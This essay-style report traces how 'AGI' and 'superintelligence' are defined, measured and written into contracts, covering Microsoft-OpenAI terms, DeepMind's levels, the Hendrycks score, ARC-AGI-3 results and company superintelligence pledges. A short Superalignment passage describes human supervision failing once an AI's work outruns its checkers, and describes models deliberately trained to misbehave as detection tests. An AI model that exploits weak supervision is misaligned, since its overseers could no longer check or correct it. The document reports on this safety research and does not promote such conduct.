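In a February 2025 podcast, Nadella said that companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone were doing a kind of benchmark hacking, which means getting a high score on a test without the ability the test should measure. In Reuters's wording, he seems to dismiss AGI itself, but the longer quotation in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* shows that he was talking about attributing the milestone "to ourselves". His own test was whether the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year.

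At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. Statisticians in every country would help to measure such growth, so no company could declare it by itself. But Nadella's test measures how people use machines rather than what the machines can do. A system that could do every job would fail the test if governments banned it or firms took ten years to reorganise around it, because growth would stay low.

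Nadella also had a stake in how AGI was defined. Under the agreement then in force, Microsoft would lose rights and income if OpenAI declared AGI, so it benefited from a standard that no one was likely to meet for many years. His objection to self-declared milestones still holds, because a company should not be the sole judge of a claim it profits from. OpenAI and Microsoft partly accepted this in their next agreement.

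Microsoft (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October, the day of OpenAI's restructuring. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. Until AGI, those rights would remain exclusive, and only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, could offer other companies' software direct access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

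The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier terms had forbidden, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this work before AGI was officially recognized, it had to stay below a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above what existing systems needed. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

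A declaration would still have moved a lot of money. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and these payments would essentially have stopped at AGI. For every $10 billion in revenue, OpenAI would have saved about $2 billion. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so its share of that saving would have been only about $540 million.

The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could do nothing if OpenAI made no declaration, because its job was only to check one. This gap mattered little in practice, since OpenAI had the stronger financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had little reason to complain if it did not. The bigger problem was that it was unclear what standard the experts would apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had announced neither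 the panel's members nor its criteria, and that Altman and Nadella showed in a joint podcast that they had no common definition of AGI.

The contract defined AGI, as the trial later revealed, but an expert who had read the definition would still have faced all the choices in the table above. Independence would have helped the panel choose honestly, but not decide whether to count jobs or pay.

In August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that relied on the term AGI, Altman called it "not a super useful term". A term can be useless for describing progress but still necessary in a contract if an older contract depends on it and neither side will give up its rights without getting something in return.

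### The end of the clause

In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they changed the terms again. OpenAI said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

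Willison, The Verge and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, all took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. Their reading is convincing, because a payment that continues whatever OpenAI builds cannot also stop when it builds AGI.

| Terms | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | AGI would fall outside its licence and commercial terms |
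| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, subject to the profit condition | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify it | Its exclusive rights and most of its income from OpenAI's revenue would end, but not its access to models |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in its payments or its licence to models and products |

Microsoft and OpenAI had made contract terms depend on the arrival of AGI, which they could not define, and they replaced that condition with dates and amounts. Microsoft gained certainty about its income until 2030, and OpenAI gained a cap on what it owed and the freedom to sell elsewhere. Neither company had to concede anything about what AGI is or how soon it might arrive.

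Another contract may still use AGI as a trigger. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft, and The Information reported that a large part of Amazon's money could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI, because he considered AGI a "near-term thing". The reported Amazon condition is compatible with this, because achieving AGI would release money rather than end a right. Amazon and OpenAI would still have to agree on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

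## Measuring AGI, and claims that it has arrived

OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract without agreeing on how to recognise it. Researchers had been working on that problem since 2023, and by 2026 they had produced several definitions that testers could try to apply. Over the same period, other researchers and some executives claimed that AGI already existed. Some used less demanding definitions than the testers did, and others gave none.

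### Levels of AGI

A group at Google DeepMind that included Shane Legg compared nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*). Their "Levels of AGI" are modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

The scheme grades performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. A general system doesn't need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. The scheme's examples are from 2023.

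| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
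| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None ("Artificial Superintelligence") |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they called it an "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly reports that they said such systems had not reached any level of AGI.

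From the second level up, the scheme compares a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at programming. No person could meet this standard across all skills. Morris and colleagues nevertheless thought this level best matched Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

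"Levels of AGI" does not always follow its own definitions. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's pictures are better than most people can draw. But the paper defines Expert as better than 90 per cent of skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing.

The scheme also makes superintelligence the highest level of AGI. A machine that narrowly beat the best person at each of a wide range of tasks would qualify as superintelligent, but it would not meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which requires an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains.

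Morris and colleagues did not propose a test, and they hesitated to say how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a machine reaches the Expert level on 60 tasks out of 100 and is no better than an unskilled person at the other 40. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if "most" means at least 90 per cent. They expected the right figure to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent.

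*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the scheme has five grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". They graded generality too in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), but that leaves open how general a system must be to count as AGI.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets both the tasks and the pass mark for AGI. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult.

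To decide what that covers, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well on together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. They took ten broad domains, gave each 10 points, and defined AGI as a score of 100. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical machine that is perfect at everything except storing new memories.

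| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Perfect except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
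| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **90** |

A machine that scores zero in one domain can total at most 90, because the other nine are worth 10 points each. GPT-5 could therefore gain another 33 points and still be unable to retain anything new from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues say a machine like the one in the last column has a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores, because a machine with 9 points in every domain would also total 90 but have no serious weakness.

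*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Multiplying them would prevent this, since a single zero makes the product zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero and the measure would show no progress between them. The objection weakens the score more than the definition. AGI requires all 100 points, so the forgetful machine is not AGI however high its other scores, but the total doesn't show how close a machine is to AGI.

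Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If long-term memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score about 51.

A full score is also harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests, because the tests cover calculus, art history, musical judgement and reaction time. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not anyone with a college degree. Since speed is one of the ten domains, a machine that answered every question correctly but slowly would not qualify as AGI.

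Some abilities earn no points. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which reuses the ten domains, notes that one standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. The missing ones are mostly physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, but they seem to include specialised knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out professional know-how because they wanted to measure human-level thinking, not economic usefulness, and they pointed out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They suggested a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost every job, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

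Their definition also does not specify whether a machine may wait for instructions, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A program that did every task perfectly when asked, but never started anything itself, might score 100. It would not meet the requirement in OpenAI's Charter that AGI be "highly autonomous".

### Profiles without a pass mark

In March 2026 another DeepMind group, again including Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which divides cognition into ten faculties but does not combine them into a total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require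 several of these at once.

Testers would give a system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. If a system had poor memory, its profile would show a very low score for that faculty. Burnell and colleagues gave examples of profiles but did not say what profile a system would need to count as AGI.

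One of their examples is a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties. They describe it as matching at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real proportion must be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Nobody could yet complete such a profile, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create these tests.

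Burnell and colleagues also recommended testing the whole AI product, meaning the model plus the software around it, which may include a search engine or a program for running code. They admitted that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system can also prevent a test from measuring the intended ability. If a machine looks up the date of a battle online, the tester learns about its ability to search but nothing about its memory.

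### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that intelligence is always specialised, objected in 2019 to judging intelligence by performance at all. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. If one program masters a game after 100 rounds and another reaches the same standard after 10 million, they score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

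ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies this idea to AGI. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public to play. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so the comparison is with successful players.

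Language models scored very poorly on these games at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness, which lacked these features, understated what an earlier model could do.

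The two famous figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent. Astra's main difficulty with the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out.

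Newspapers often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's on this measure.

Which score better measures AGI depends on what one is testing. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next without help. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, which favours the higher score. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more suspicious of that score. They use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that hides a weakness, and their main example is a model that relies on a very large working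 memory because it cannot store long-term memories. ARC Prize now publishes both scores but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, and acknowledged that Astra had overtaken them. But counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 attempts by human participants, before bonuses. The count also leaves out what Astra learned in training, although Chollet's idea of efficiency covers all of a system's experience.

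ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had also warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard after the result. But the standard will keep changing, because ARC Prize responds to each success by looking for new tasks that people can do and machines cannot. On this approach, AGI arrives when the testers can find no more such tasks, but it would be hard to tell whether none existed or the testers had just failed to think of them.

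### Claims of arrival

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay arguing that AGI was already here. They considered generality the key property. Models such as GPT-4 could discuss many topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. The essay compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was primitive but already general-purpose.

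Their claim is true if AGI means breadth with no particular standard of performance. That reading is respectable, since Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition set no human standard either. Morris and colleagues replied that a model is not yet good enough if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct. On the DeepMind scale, the claim is equivalent to saying that Emerging AGI exists, and Morris and colleagues agreed that it does.

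The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, went further in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, arguing that language models had reached human-level general intelligence. People count as generally intelligent although no one is perfect or knows every field, so they thought it unfair to demand more of a machine. Their claim is true if AGI means roughly the breadth and competence of one person, with strengths allowed to make up for weaknesses.

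The claim that AGI has arrived is false by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues if the models still cannot store lasting memories. But Chen's side can reasonably reply that a person with severe amnesia would also lose up to 10 points, and few people would conclude that such a person lacks general intelligence.

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said AGI had already arrived, but he was using an unusually easy test. He had in mind something like an app that becomes hugely popular and then fades, and he said a large number of such AI agents would have no chance of building a company like Nvidia. His claim is true if one short-lived commercial success is enough. Like the $100 billion condition in OpenAI's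 contract, this test depends on the market as much as on the AI's abilities.

The claims of September 2026 came with no test. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding that "it might be about this model". Huang then posted that "AGI has arrived" and, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems on which OpenAI had trained Astra. Both men had a commercial interest in the claims. A formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have threatened Microsoft's income a year earlier, but not by September 2026.

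Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's statement as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones but began the smartphone era, and Astra might similarly begin an AGI era. This reading makes the claim hard to refute, because only later events could show whether it was right. Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI". He sees no public evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the standard for AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

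The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, and that nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, for example, the society had to cite results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof for a famous problem about fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped formalise and verify it.

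Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had published earlier. It has ten very different tasks, and they proposed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality, so optimists at least know in advance what would change a sceptic's mind.

Astra is clearly AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, but so were the models of 2023. It may also have reached DeepMind's Competent level. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a set of extremely hard mathematical problems and scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. These figures can't establish whether it reached that level, which depends on how it compares with skilled adults across a much wider range of tasks. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is more careful than a flat denial and fits the evidence better.

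The argument had not ended by December 2026, though newer models had overtaken Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that the latest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. A single level or total would not show this change. In the same week, Sam Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's report of his remarks, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), does not use the term AGI.

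### Whether to keep the term

Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, because people define it in different ways. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already replaced it with "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, because he found "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies of it, each working faster than a person.

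Amodei's description is more informative than most definitions of AGI because it specifies whom the machine must outperform and how it works. The term "powerful AI", however, is at least as vague as "AGI" to anyone who has not read the essay. His description also sets a higher standard than AGI, so a company that switched terms would be referring to a more capable system as well as changing the name.

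Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people seem general to themselves only because they rarely think of the problems they cannot solve. Even a grid of nine squares, each black or white, produces a vast number of such problems. The grid can show 512 patterns, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules for sorting them into two groups. People could learn only a tiny fraction of those rules, such as "more black than white".

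Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis is right on this point, which Goertzel had also made in defence of the word. Nearly all of the 10¹⁵⁴ rules are arbitrary lists that no one will ever need. But LeCun's argument counts against treating human abilities as the natural limit of generality. Legg, Hendrycks and ARC Prize all base their definitions on tasks that people can do, so "human-level AI" would be a more accurate name for what they define.

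In a harsher essay for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, because it promises a transformation that is always a few years away and is flexible enough to survive every failed prediction. The comparison fits some claims better than others. Brockman's remark about how people may look back on 2026 has this flexibility, but anyone can check a score of 57 out of 100 by repeating the tests. Companies that want to build AGI also say so in their mission statements, whereas conspiracy theories are about secret plans.

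The term "AGI" never had a very firm meaning. Gubrud introduced it in a paper about war, and Goertzel chose it partly to attract money and volunteers. Musser, in the Scientific American report *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, suggests that the meaning has slipped since the time when the term appeared only in technical papers, but its early users had no shared technical meaning to restore.

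One reason to keep the term "AGI" is that it was meant to convey breadth. A system that can learn most jobs might take over the work of an office, which a chess program cannot do however well it plays. Morris and colleagues add that people use the concept to state goals, make predictions and discuss risks, and they would still need a word for it if "AGI" disappeared. A replacement would attract the same companies and publicity. The term is also written into contracts and mission statements, and Amazon's reported agreement with OpenAI may still depend on it.

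Researchers can keep using the term AGI if they name the definition each time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* in effect recommends this by sorting claims according to the kind of definition behind them. People can check claims such as "Astra is an Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale" and "GPT-5 scores 57 on the Hendrycks tests". A chief executive who says only that AGI has arrived gives the public nothing to check, and would tell them more by listing what the machine can do.

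## Superintelligence as a company goal and a government term

While researchers argued about whether AGI had arrived, several companies announced they were working on superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book had popularized the word mainly as a warning. OpenAI repeated the warning in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was promising everyone a superintelligence of their own. In September 2026, President Trump made "superintelligence" the US government's term for all artificial intelligence.

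### OpenAI's two posts of 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they did not specify the term further. The closest they came to a standard was a forecast that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

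OpenAI's forecast sets a lower standard than Bostrom's, which requires a large margin over humans in nearly all fields. A machine slightly better than experts in 60 fields out of 100 would meet the first half of the forecast. The second half requires matching the output of one of the largest corporations, which employ more than a million people, and enough copies of a program with ordinary abilities could produce that much.

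The definition also depends on what AGI means. If AGI is a machine that matches the median skilled adult, "dramatically more capable" suggests a machine that outperforms nearly every specialist. But if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right to argue in October 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI, a program that did most office jobs well might qualify as superintelligence.

The difference matters because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted special rules for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, while companies could develop weaker models without licences or audits. They gave no figure for either level, but suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which are easier to measure than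 intelligence.

Altman and his co-authors accepted that superintelligence might threaten human existence, but gave two reasons why OpenAI was building it. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work.

Six weeks later OpenAI announced a team to work on the danger, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They explained in a footnote that they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to "stress a much higher capability level". They were unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they aimed at the harder problem.

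Their reasoning implies that the special problem of superintelligence begins at a practical threshold, the point where human supervision fails. Developers were training chatbots partly by having people judge the answers, and people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. Supervision can fail in a single field. If a program writes software too complicated for anyone to check, its supervisors have the problem even if the program can do nothing else. When the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained OpenAI's distinction to its newsletter readers, it said that AGI is about breadth, which this threshold does not require.

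Leike and Sutskever planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and run it on a vast amount of computing power, so that it could work out how to make more intelligent systems do what people intend. To test the method, they would train some models to misbehave and check whether they could detect the misbehavior. They gave themselves four years. Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

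### Safe Superintelligence and Altman's essays

A month later Sutskever started a company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. According to Fortune (2024), they named it Safe Superintelligence to reflect its purpose. On the company's website, the founders describe superintelligence as "within reach" and promise "one goal and one product". They do not define superintelligence or propose a test for it, so an outsider could not tell whether a given machine was the promised product.

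The founders plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", so the word "safe" does not limit what the machine can do. They do not explain how they would measure this lead, and it is hard to say what being ahead would mean because safety and capability have no common unit.

Altman made superintelligence OpenAI's aim in two 2025 essays. In *Reflections*, published in January, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", which he did not define. He expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people could achieve alone.

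In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was above all "a superintelligence research company". He also wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. By this measure of influence, a popular search engine would also be more powerful than Einstein, although it could not have produced his theories. Altman still wanted researchers to solve the safety problem first, and companies then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

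### Meta's personal superintelligence

In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. He explained the aim a month later in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Slow improvement need not lead to the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

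Zuckerberg described superintelligence by what it would do for its owner, such as helping people create things, have adventures and be better friends. It might run on glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He did not define the term or say which abilities a machine would need. An assistant with ordinary intelligence and an excellent memory could do some of what he described, such as reminding someone of a friend's birthday. Goldman (2025) asked in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the money Meta was spending.

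Zuckerberg used "personal" to mean that the machine works towards the user's goals, not that it is modest in ability or that the user owns it. He said that others in the industry, whom he didn't name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work" and leave people to live on a dole. The quoted phrase resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, so he probably had OpenAI in mind.

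A program can serve a user's goals without belonging to the user. If it runs on Meta's servers, people can use it only as long as Meta allows. Meta could give them something closer to ownership by releasing its models for anyone to download and run, as it had done with earlier ones. But Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less.

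The word "personal" therefore limits the machine's purpose, but only loosely. It rules out a machine that pursues centrally set goals, but hardly any goal a user might have. If two applicants for the same job each have a personal superintelligence, at least one of the machines will fail to get its user the job. If one applicant wants to sabotage the other, Meta has to decide whether the machine should help, and then the user's goals are no longer the only ones that count.

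### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined the term more clearly than the other companies had. He wrote that AGI is often seen as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence is when it can go far beyond that. This is close to Bostrom's definition, although Suleyman set no test for "far beyond".

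He then said that Microsoft would build "humanist" superintelligence instead of such a machine. He described this as a set of systems for particular problems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limits on how independently they can act. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a version for the opinion website Project Syndicate, adds that humanist superintelligence must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

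Suleyman's essay uses "humanist" to describe the machine's purpose, as in everyday use, but also to limit the range of things it can do and its freedom to act without people. The limit on range is the largest departure from Bostrom's definition, which excludes an intellect that excels in only one field, although Bostrom himself had used a similar phrase in 2003.

Suleyman's main example is medicine. He predicted a "medical superintelligence" within a few years, with "expert level performance" across all diagnosis. Matching experts is a lower standard than "superintelligence" usually implies, but the results he cited went beyond it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes a difficult case for readers to diagnose. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of these cases, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. Microsoft acknowledged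 that the doctors in its study had worked without the colleagues and textbooks they would normally consult, so the gap in normal practice is probably smaller.

His other examples fit less well. He promised everyone an AI companion that would help them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, but a companion that can teach any school subject and discuss any personal problem is not specific to a domain. The specialised systems could also combine into a general one. If an assistant can consult a medical superintelligence, a legal one and one for every other field, the combination may exceed humans in nearly all fields although no single system does. The limit on range would then hold only if the systems were kept separate, a condition Suleyman did not discuss.

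Suleyman wanted limits because, he wrote, nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". He conceded that less careful companies might move faster. His plan for humanist superintelligence does not solve this problem, because it restrains only those who adopt it.

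### Why companies chose the word

One explanation for the change of vocabulary is that AGI had come to seem too near to be an inspiring goal. Altman's January 2025 essay supports this, since he turned to superintelligence in the same passage where he expressed confidence about building AGI. But this explanation does not account for OpenAI's 2023 posts. Leike and Sutskever chose the word "superintelligence" that year because they wanted to solve a harder safety problem.

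Another explanation is that "AGI" had become too vague, but Altman complained about the term only in August 2025, seven months after announcing the new aim. OpenAI didn't gain much precision from the change, because Altman gave no threshold for superintelligence either. Suleyman complained about "ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence" in the essay that announced his own superintelligence team. OpenAI also kept AGI in its mission statement, so it added a term rather than replacing one.

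Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company's deal with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do there. Microsoft announced revised terms on 28 October and its new superintelligence team nine days later, which suggests that the contract determined when he started. It doesn't explain why he chose the word "superintelligence", because the new terms would also have let him pursue AGI under that name. Suleyman wrote that he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as an attempt to catch up in that race.

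Recruitment is a better explanation for Meta's use of "superintelligence". In January 2024, when Zuckerberg first announced general intelligence as the company's goal, he told The Verge that he had no short definition of it and that many of the best researchers wanted to work on the more ambitious problems. Eighteen months later, he was competing for the same people and calling the goal superintelligence. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As a competitor, Altman had reason to make Meta look desperate, but nobody doubts that Meta was hiring aggressively.

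The Superalignment post, Safe Superintelligence's website and Suleyman's essay all end by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so potential recruits were among the intended readers. A company could, however, add the same invitation to an announcement about any other technology. Zuckerberg's letter has no such invitation.

The need for investment explains Safe Superintelligence's use of the term better than it explains Meta's or Microsoft's. Safe Superintelligence had nothing to sell, so investors could judge it only by its founders and its goal. They reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. Meta and Microsoft could pay for their research from existing profits, although they still had to justify the expense to shareholders.

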